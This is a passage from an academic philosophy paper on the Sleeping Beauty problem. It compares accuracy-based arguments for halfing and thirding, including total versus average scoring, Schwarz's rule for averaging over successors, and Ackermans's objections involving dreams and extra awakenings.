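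| Total | Halfer (1/2, 1/2) | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Total | Rival (3/5, 3/7) | 0.487 | 0.727 |
| Average | Thirder (1/2, 1/3) | 0.694 | 0.361 |
| Average | Rival (5/12, 5/12) | 0.681 | 0.347 |

So a dominance argument is available to both sides, and each side's strategy is undominated by its own standard.

The original theorem doesn't settle the matter because Briggs and Pettigrew require the weights on earlier and later credences to be the same in every state. If we total accuracy over Beauty's awakenings, her waking credence has weight 1 if the coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, which no constant weights can reproduce. If we average instead, the weight is 1 in both states, so the theorem applies as it stands to propositions about the coin. The naive application at the start of this section was therefore equivalent to averaging, at least for Heads.

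It was not equivalent for "it is Monday", which is true at one tails waking and false at the other. The Brier score makes this easy to handle. If Beauty has the same credence a in some proposition at k wakings, her total inaccuracy is

k(a − v)² + a constant,

where v is the fraction of those wakings at which the proposition is true. The constant doesn't depend on a, so it drops out of every comparison. We can then treat the tails world as if it had a single later time at which "it is Monday" has truth value 1/2. That later time has weight 2 if we are adding and 1 if we are averaging.

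The same reasoning about weighted minimums now covers any number of worlds and wakings, provided the believer's evidence is the same at all of them. A strategy with prior c avoids dominance exactly when c is a probability function and the waking credence in X is

the sum of c(s)k(s)v(s) over all states s, divided by the sum of c(s)k(s),

where k(s) is the weight of the wakings in s and v(s) is the fraction of them at which X is true. If k(s) is the number of wakings, this gives the Thirder Rule, and if k(s) is always 1, it gives the Halfer Rule. Both also split Tails evenly between the days. So there is a dominance argument for each of Briggs's rules in cases like Beauty's, and the only difference between them is k.

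### What dominance leaves open

Dominance constrains the pair of credences but doesn't determine either one. Under total scoring, Beauty is undominated if she has credence 2/3 in Heads on Sunday and the halfer's credence of 1/2 on waking, since 1/2 is 2/3 divided by 4/3. Her mistake is her Sunday credence of 2/3 that a fair coin will land heads. We need the Principal Principle to rule that out, and only then does total scoring require a waking credence of 1/3.

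Halfers can question whether being dominated counts against their strategy, since every strategy that dominates it includes a Sunday credence other than 1/2, which is the wrong credence for a fair coin. If we hold Beauty's Sunday credence at 1/2 and vary only her plan, no waking credence from 0 to 1 is dominated, because moving it toward the truth in one state moves it away from the truth in the other.

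The reply has some force, but it also applies outside Sleeping Beauty. In the die example from the previous section, the dominating strategy also started with credences that don't match the chances of a fair die. Anyone who finds the reply convincing here should find the original argument equally unconvincing whenever the believer knows the chances. Thirders can avoid the problem by returning to expected inaccuracy, which takes the Sunday credence as given, but then they lose whatever advantage dominance had over expected inaccuracy.

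### Four scoring rules

If Beauty's Sunday credence is 1/2, then under each of the following rules her credences in H1, T1 and T2 are proportional to the weights that her waking credences receive in those positions.

| Which wakings count | Weights of H1, T1, T2 on waking | Heads on waking | Monday on waking | Heads after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First awakening only | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
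| Average over all successors | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Average, recomputed after each piece of evidence | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The first row is steadfast halfing. The second is Schwarz's own rule, which yields Lewisian halfing. His rule averages over all the later states in which Beauty's beliefs result directly from her present plan. The third row is the double halfers' rule, and the last is the thirders'.

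The two averaging rules differ only in what happens to T1 when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Let z be her credence in Heads at that point. On Schwarz's rule T1 keeps the half weight it had before, so she minimizes

½(1 − z)² + ¼z²,

and the answer is 2/3. If we recompute the average, T1 is now the only tails position that fits her evidence, so it gets full weight. The second coefficient becomes ½ and the answer is 1/2.

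According to Schwarz, Beauty's best plan on Sunday is to have a credence of 2/3 after hearing that it is Monday, rather than the 1/2 one might expect. This holds even if she learns the day at the moment she wakes, because the tails world still contains two successors that share its weight.

We can also frame this disagreement in terms of dominance by scoring Beauty's credence in Heads on Sunday, on waking and after the announcement that it is Monday. (If she hears that it is Tuesday, she becomes certain of Tails, which adds no inaccuracy.) Suppose T1 has full weight after the announcement. The Lewisian halfer's credences of 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3 then have a total inaccuracy of 0.611 if the coin lands heads and 0.944 if it lands tails. A credence of 5/9 at all three times strongly dominates them, with totals of 0.593 and 0.926. If T1 instead has half weight, the double halfer's three credences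 of 1/2 have totals of 0.750 and 0.625. They are strongly dominated by credences of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.63, which have totals of 0.720 and 0.622.

The second row of the table also depends on whether the researchers erase Beauty's memory on Monday night if the coin lands heads. Schwarz assumes that they erase it only after tails. Ackermans points out that Elga and Lewis described the experiment differently, and that the difference changes the result. If Beauty loses her memory of Monday even after heads, her beliefs on Wednesday still come directly from her Sunday plan. Wednesday is therefore another successor and gets a share of the weight, even though she knows then that it is Wednesday.

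| Version | When Beauty loses her memory | Weights of H1, T1, T2 | Heads on waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Monday night, if tails | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | Monday night, always | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Elga | After every waking | 1/4, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/7 |

So a rule meant to support halfing supports thirding in the case Lewis discussed. That is a serious problem, since nothing about Wednesday should affect what Beauty believes on Monday about the coin.

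Ackermans proposes a repair for the halfer, on which Beauty should average only over wakings that she cannot tell apart, and add the results for those she can. Wednesday then no longer reduces Monday's weight, and her waking credence in Heads is 1/2 in all three versions. Conditionalizing on its being Monday raises that credence to 2/3, as Lewisian halfers want.

But the repaired formula gives a different answer if the researchers tell Beauty the day as she wakes. There is only one update from Sunday, the two tails wakings are distinguishable, and each gets full weight, so her credence in Heads on learning that it is Monday should be 1/2. It seems odd that a few minutes of not knowing the day should raise this credence from 1/2 to 2/3. Schwarz's unrepaired rule avoids this problem because it gives 2/3 in both cases.

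### Repeating the experiment

*Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided* calls the long-run frequency argument one of the strongest for thirding. Does scoring a whole series of experiments support it?

Suppose the researchers repeat the experiment every week with a new toss, and Beauty never remembers any earlier waking. At each waking we score her credence that *this week's* coin landed heads. However many weeks there are, the best credence is 1/3 if we add up all the scores, and 1/2 if we average the scores within each week and then add the weekly averages.

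There is also a third possibility, which is to average over all the wakings in the entire series. The best credence is then the expected fraction of wakings that follow heads. With two weeks there are four equally likely sequences of tosses:

| Tosses | Wakings that follow heads | All wakings | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Heads, tails | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Tails, heads | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
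| Tails, tails | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The mean of these fractions is 5/12. With three weeks it is 31/80, or about 0.39, and it approaches 1/3 as the series gets longer.

For a single experiment this is ordinary averaging and gives 1/2, so it isn't a fifth rule for the original problem. But it does show that a long-run frequency of 1/3 doesn't settle what Beauty should believe when there is only one toss. The drawback is that her credence about this week's coin depends on how many other weeks there are, even though the tosses are independent. Halfers can avoid that by averaging week by week, but they then need a reason to treat the week as the unit.

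## Arguments about which awakenings should count

Kierland and Monton give one argument for minimizing Beauty's total inaccuracy across awakenings and another for minimizing her average inaccuracy. Those who favor the total can say that she wants all her opinions to be accurate, and that she has two if the coin lands tails. Those who favor the average can say that a believer deciding what to think now should care only about how accurate she is now. Beauty can't tell which awakening this is, so her best estimate of her present inaccuracy, supposing tails, is the average over both. Kierland and Monton find neither argument conclusive, so they permit both goals.

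Pettigrew was just as doubtful in an unpublished manuscript that Builes quotes in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*. He had found no argument for preferring one goal over the other and thought it "hard to imagine how such an argument might go", since it would also have to explain away the appeal of the rejected goal.

Allowing Beauty to minimize either total or average inaccuracy still rules out some credences. If her Sunday credence in Heads is 1/2, a waking credence of 2/5 violates the dominance conditions for both totals and averages. To defend it, she would need a reason to give the two tails wakings together one and a half times the weight of the heads waking. But allowing both goals weakens the charge of inconsistency, because thirders' and halfers' strategies each guarantee needless inaccuracy only by a standard that the people who hold them are free to reject.

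### Caring only about the present

Builes argues that averaging is correct if we accept *time-slice rationality*, a view that Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss have defended. On this view, what a person ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on what she believes at other times, and she should treat her own past and future opinions as she treats other people's. One motivation for the view is that puzzles about personal identity, such as whether anyone survives teleportation, seem irrelevant to what a person should believe.

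The test case is Duplicating Beauty, which Kierland and Monton discussed before Builes. In Builes's version, Beauty wakes on Monday, and a coin is tossed that night. If it lands heads, there is no second waking. If it lands tails, a perfect duplicate of her wakes on Tuesday with the same experiences. So a Beauty who has just woken doesn't know whether she is the original or the duplicate. The case matches Sleeping Beauty except that the two tails wakings belong to different people.

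If Beauty wants to minimize her own total inaccuracy, her credence in heads should be 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty but 1/2 in Duplicating Beauty, because nobody in the tails world of Duplicating Beauty wakes twice. Kierland and Monton accept this difference because they think a believer should not make her own beliefs less accurate to improve someone else's. Builes instead sees it as a reason to reject minimizing totals, because the difference depends entirely on who is identical to whom.

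This argument works against a believer who totals only her *own* inaccuracy. But she could total the inaccuracy of everyone in her position, whoever they are. That goal gives 1/3 in both cases and doesn't involve personal identity. To exclude it, Builes needs the stronger claim that Beauty should care only about her current time-slice, meaning herself as she is at this moment.

Builes makes that claim and supports averaging with an analogy to population ethics. In the analogy, one world contains three people with well-being 10, 20 and 30, and another contains two people with 25 each. The first has the higher total, 60 against 50. But a selfish person who didn't know which inhabitant she would be would prefer the second, because she would expect 25 there and only 20 in the first. Likewise, a believer who cares only about her present accuracy, but doesn't know which waking is hers, should average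 accuracy over the wakings that might be hers.

The analogy justifies averaging *within* a world, but Beauty also has to decide how much weight to give each world. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, she will expect her current waking credence to be the most accurate one right now, whether it is the thirder's 1/3 or the halfer's 1/2. Builes gets 1/2 by weighting the worlds by the coin's chances, but thirders dispute that Beauty's waking credence should match those chances. In a footnote, Builes says that the weights should be her credences in the various positions and uses Elga's indifference principle to equalize them within each world, but this doesn't settle the weights between worlds. So caring only about present accuracy doesn't seem to settle whether her credence should be 1/3 or 1/2.

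Time-slice rationality also undercuts the argument it was supposed to extend. Briggs and Pettigrew add a believer's inaccuracy at one time to her inaccuracy at another, but someone who cares only about the present has no reason to minimize that sum. Without the sum, any two probability functions are acceptable at their respective times, however badly they fit together. Builes's double halfer has credence 1/2 on both days because she applies the same rational prior to what her evidence implies about the world, not because her Sunday credence constrains her Monday one.

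Briggs and Pettigrew defend the sum by saying that it is better for a person to be more accurate over a lifetime, "in total or on average". They don't consider Beauty, but in her case both versions favor thirding. If we score her on Sunday and at each waking, averaging over her lifetime divides her total score by two if the coin lands heads and by three if it lands tails. Dividing every strategy's score in a given world by the same number can't change which strategies dominate which. So if her Sunday credence in heads is 1/2, she still avoids dominance only if her waking credence is 1/3. A dominance argument for halfing requires averaging the waking scores first and then adding Sunday's, and lifetime accuracy gives no reason to do that.

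### Averaging over successors

Schwarz keeps the norms that link beliefs across time and asks how Beauty should plan on Sunday to update her beliefs. The simplest answer is to count only Monday's awakening, since it is her next one, but this leads to steadfast halfing, on which she is certain when she wakes that it is Monday.

To show what is wrong with this, Schwarz considers a case without the coin. Suppose Beauty knows that she will wake on both days and that the drug will reset her beliefs in between. Ideally she would be certain of the right day each time, but the reset makes that impossible. If she is certain on both days that it is Monday, her Brier scores for "it is Monday" are 0 and then 1, for a total of 1. If she has credence 1/2 on both days, she scores 1/4 each time, for a total of 1/2, which is better because lower Brier scores mean greater accuracy.

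Schwarz generalizes this into a rule about *doxastic fission*, which occurs when the credences from a believer's next update will appear at more than one later point, whichever update she chooses. Schwarz proposes that all of those appearances should count equally when we evaluate the update.

One might object that Beauty needn't worry about fission if the coin lands heads, because fission happens only on tails. Nobody would then tamper with her memory, and she could follow shifted conditionalization without trouble. Schwarz replies that if the norms could depend on the toss in this way, they would also require her to be certain of Heads whenever the coin lands heads. She could comply by dogmatically believing Heads, but her accuracy would be luck, and what she ought to believe can't depend on facts that could so easily have been different.

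We still need to decide how to weigh two tails wakings against one heads waking. Schwarz addresses this with a teleportation story. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. While he sleeps, a machine will scan and destroy his body and build a copy on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine will also build a copy on Tuesday. Fred's credence in Tails rises to 2/3 when he wakes if we add up the copies' inaccuracies, but stays at 1/2 if we average them.

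Schwarz thinks 2/3 can't be right. It would require someone undecided about Everettian quantum mechanics, on which people constantly branch into copies, to become more and more confident in it without receiving any unexpected evidence. Kierland and Monton have a similar worry about a hypothesis on which the world splits into a billion duplicates every second. Frank Arntzenius, who favors 1/3 for Duplicating Beauty, told them his prior credence in that hypothesis is 0. They object that not even God's testimony could then persuade him.

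Schwarz also appeals to Reflection, the principle that a person's credence in a proposition about the world should equal the credence she expects to have in it later. Under total scoring, Fred has credence 1/2 in Tails on Sunday but knows that each of his successors will have credence 2/3.

That is a real problem for totals, because no way of weighting the successors will turn 2/3 into 1/2. But Reflection is less friendly to Schwarz's own view once the copies learn where they are. On his rule, the copy on Monday then has credence 2/3 in *Heads*, and any copy on Tuesday has credence 0. Fred knows on Sunday that there will be a Monday copy with credence 2/3, yet his own credence is 1/2. Reflection holds if he first averages over the copies in each world:

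½ × 2/3 + ½ × ½(2/3 + 0) = 1/2.

But this version of Reflection already assumes averaging. A double halfer can apply the principle to the Monday copy alone and find that her credence of 1/2 satisfies it. So we can't use Reflection to decide between the two kinds of halfing unless we have already chosen how to treat successors. Schwarz does not discuss this difficulty.

Schwarz's last objection to totals is that their verdicts depend on whether accuracy scores are positive or negative. If the scores are positive, splitting into many people with very inaccurate beliefs is better than remaining one person with very accurate beliefs. If they are negative, remaining one inaccurate person is better than splitting into many accurate ones. Both conclusions seem absurd, and it is strange that the sign should matter at all.

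Beauty's plans, however, don't affect how many times she wakes, so adding a constant to every accuracy score changes their expected totals by the same amount. The best waking credence is still 1/3, whether the scores are positive or negative. The objection shows that total accuracy is a poor measure of whether fission is good, but a thirder only needs it to compare plans for a fixed set of wakings. Ackermans gives a reason to prefer it for that purpose. On Sunday, Beauty is as likely to end up in H1 as in both T1 and T2, so it is hard to see why she should discount her future accuracy in T1 and T2.

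Schwarz acknowledges a further difference between Fred and Beauty. If the coin lands heads, Fred doesn't exist on Tuesday, whereas Beauty exists but is asleep. Schwarz thinks that Fred's evidence on waking therefore arguably supports Heads to degree 1/2, while Beauty's supports it to degree 1/3. A thirder could accept 1/2 for Fred without accepting it for Beauty.

Schwarz explains in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem* that the analogy also fails later in the week. Suppose that the next night the machine sends Fred on to a third moon, Wednesday, but that after tails it sends only the Tuesday copy and destroys the Monday one. If Fred wakes on Wednesday, he has survived a night that he might not have survived after tails, so his credence in Heads should rise to 2/3. Applying the fission model mechanically to Beauty would give her 2/3 on Wednesday too. Schwarz leans toward 1/2, which he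 considers the intuitive answer, though he doesn't have a full derivation of it. He points out that Beauty, unlike Fred, can't reasonably congratulate herself on still being alive.

### What the evidence supports

Although Schwarz is a halfer, he accepts the main arguments for 1/3 as arguments about evidence. Beauty's memory of how the experiment works, by itself, equally supports the four combinations of Heads or Tails with Monday or Tuesday. Being awake rules out the combination of Heads and Tuesday. Each of the three remaining combinations then has probability 1/3, and only one of them includes Heads.

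Schwarz denies that Beauty must therefore believe Heads to degree 1/3. That would follow from *evidentialism*, the view that people should proportion their beliefs to their present evidence. Ordinary conditionalization doesn't require this, because it makes her new credences depend on her old ones as well. Forgetting is a loss by that standard, even if her later beliefs perfectly match her remaining evidence. Schwarz traces much of the dispute over Sleeping Beauty to disagreement about whether only present evidence matters.

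I think this explains well why the two sides talk past each other. It is less convincing as a defense of 1/2, since someone who accepts norms across time can still prefer totals to averages. Rejecting evidentialism allows for halfing, but the case for halfing also depends on averaging.

### Beauty's dreams

Ackermans argues that traditional Lewisian halfers are inconsistent by their own standards. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream, in which she knows she is dreaming, early on Monday and again early on Tuesday. The researchers wake her after each dream, except on Tuesday if the coin landed heads. They erase her memory of Monday however the coin lands.

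Lewis held that only new relevant evidence can change Beauty's credence in Heads, and that waking up provides none. Dreaming gives her even less evidence than waking, so her credence in Heads while dreaming should still be 1/2. But she doesn't know what day it is, so she must give some credence to the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. Her credence p in H1, the possibility that it is Monday and the coin landed heads, must therefore be less than 1/2.

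When the researchers wake her, she can rule out Heads and Tuesday. This is a belief discovery, like learning that it is Monday, so Lewisian halfers should let her conditionalize on it. Her credence in Heads becomes

p/(p + 1/2),

which is less than 1/2 whenever p is. If she also considers the two days equally likely and independent of the coin while dreaming, p is 1/4 and the result is the thirder's 1/3.

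A halfer might object that Beauty can learn that she is being woken but can never learn that she isn't, since she would be asleep. Ackermans replies with a case in which someone doesn't know which day in June it is. She will be killed in five seconds if a coin lands heads, unless today is June 1. If she survives, she should become confident of tails, although she could never have learned that she was dead. Conditionalizing lowers her credence in heads to 1/31, whereas moving all her credence in heads to "heads and it is June 1" would leave it at 1/2.

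This is a good answer to the objection, but it doesn't show that double halfers are wrong. The date of the toss is a fact about the world, so her survival eliminates possible worlds, and Meacham's rule also gives 1/31. In Beauty's case, both dreams occur in the same world. Being woken eliminates no world, so a double halfer can keep her credence at 1/2. Ackermans agrees that the dreaming argument does not refute double halfing.

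A Lewisian halfer might object that the original Beauty doesn't dream. Ackermans answers that Beauty's dreams give her no evidence about the coin, so on an evidentialist view they can't affect what she should believe when she wakes. A halfer who rejects evidentialism has to explain why a dream should matter. A Beauty who hasn't dreamed can also work out what she would have believed if she had, and it isn't clear why she shouldn't adopt those credences.

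Schwarz's published work contains most of a reply to this argument. In his version, the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday only after tails. If she dreamed on Tuesday after heads, she would remember Monday, so when she has no such memory she can already rule out Heads and Tuesday. Ackermans concedes that the argument doesn't apply there. For the version where her memory is erased however the coin lands, Schwarz already accepts thirding in a similar case. In that case, Beauty wakes on both days whether the coin lands heads or tails, and she gets a signal on Tuesday if it landed heads. Before the signal is due, she should give all four possibilities equal credence, and when no signal comes, her credence in Heads should fall to 1/3. Dreams on both days have the same effect because they also give her two successors in the heads world.

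Schwarz could say that a dreamless Beauty shouldn't adopt the credences she would have in the dreaming case because they belong to a plan for different circumstances. Someone who will split only after tails need not adopt the credences that would be best if she were going to split either way. This reply is not in his paper, and it will persuade only people who have already given up evidentialism.

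### Awakenings that seem irrelevant

Ackermans also objects to Schwarz's averaging rule itself, because it is sensitive to wakings that seem irrelevant to Beauty's situation. In one variant of the problem, she wakes once after heads and a million times after tails, with her memory reset after each tails waking. On every day after Tuesday, she immediately learns what day it is. Monday and Tuesday are exactly as in the original problem. But the rule now gives each tails waking only a millionth of the weight of the tails world, so on Monday Beauty should have a credence of about 0.999998 in Heads.

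Schwarz could defend this number for a version of Fred with a million copies, all but two of whom immediately learn which moon they are on. Almost no tails copy fails to learn his location, so failing to learn it looks like strong evidence for Heads. Schwarz hasn't made this reply in print, and it is much less plausible for Beauty, who knew all along that she would wake on Monday without learning the day, whichever way the coin landed.

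Ackermans's repair, which averages only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, brings her credence back to 1/2. If she dreams on both days, the repaired formula gives 1/3. (Ackermans's paper prints 1/2 at this point, apparently by mistake, since it goes on to say that the dreaming and dreamless cases differ.)

Ackermans thinks that even the repaired rule fails, because Beauty should look more than one step ahead. She knows on Sunday that she will conditionalize when the researchers tell her it is Monday, so if accuracy is what matters, her plan should also account for her accuracy then. At that point the repaired rule gives T1 full weight, so the most accurate credence in Heads would be 1/2, but conditionalizing on a halfer's waking credences produces 2/3. Minimizing the combined Brier score for both stages gives a compromise waking credence in Heads of about 0.42. Using totals avoids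 this conflict, because a thirder's waking credences already lead to 1/2 after the announcement.

Schwarz declines to average accuracy over a believer's entire future. Suppose a coin toss tonight will determine whether you die soon after waking up tomorrow (heads) or live a long life (tails). Averaging your accuracy over the rest of your life would favor waking up confident of heads, because tomorrow morning would be most of your remaining life after heads and a tiny part of it after tails. Adding up your accuracy instead would favor waking up confident of tails, if you will forget the arrangement and keep the same credence for decades. Yet Schwarz also says he is inclined to judge an update by the whole future course of a person's beliefs and has no general rule for doing so, so his refusal to count the more distant future is not a very firm reply.

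A better reply follows from what Schwarz says about planning the whole experiment on Sunday. Looking ahead leads to 0.42 only because the repaired rule restores T1 to full weight after the announcement. On his original rule, T1 keeps its half weight, so the credence of 2/3 that a Lewisian halfer reaches by conditionalizing is also the one she would have chosen on Sunday. But Schwarz can use this reply only if he keeps the original rule, which implies that a million extra awakenings should make Beauty almost certain of Heads.
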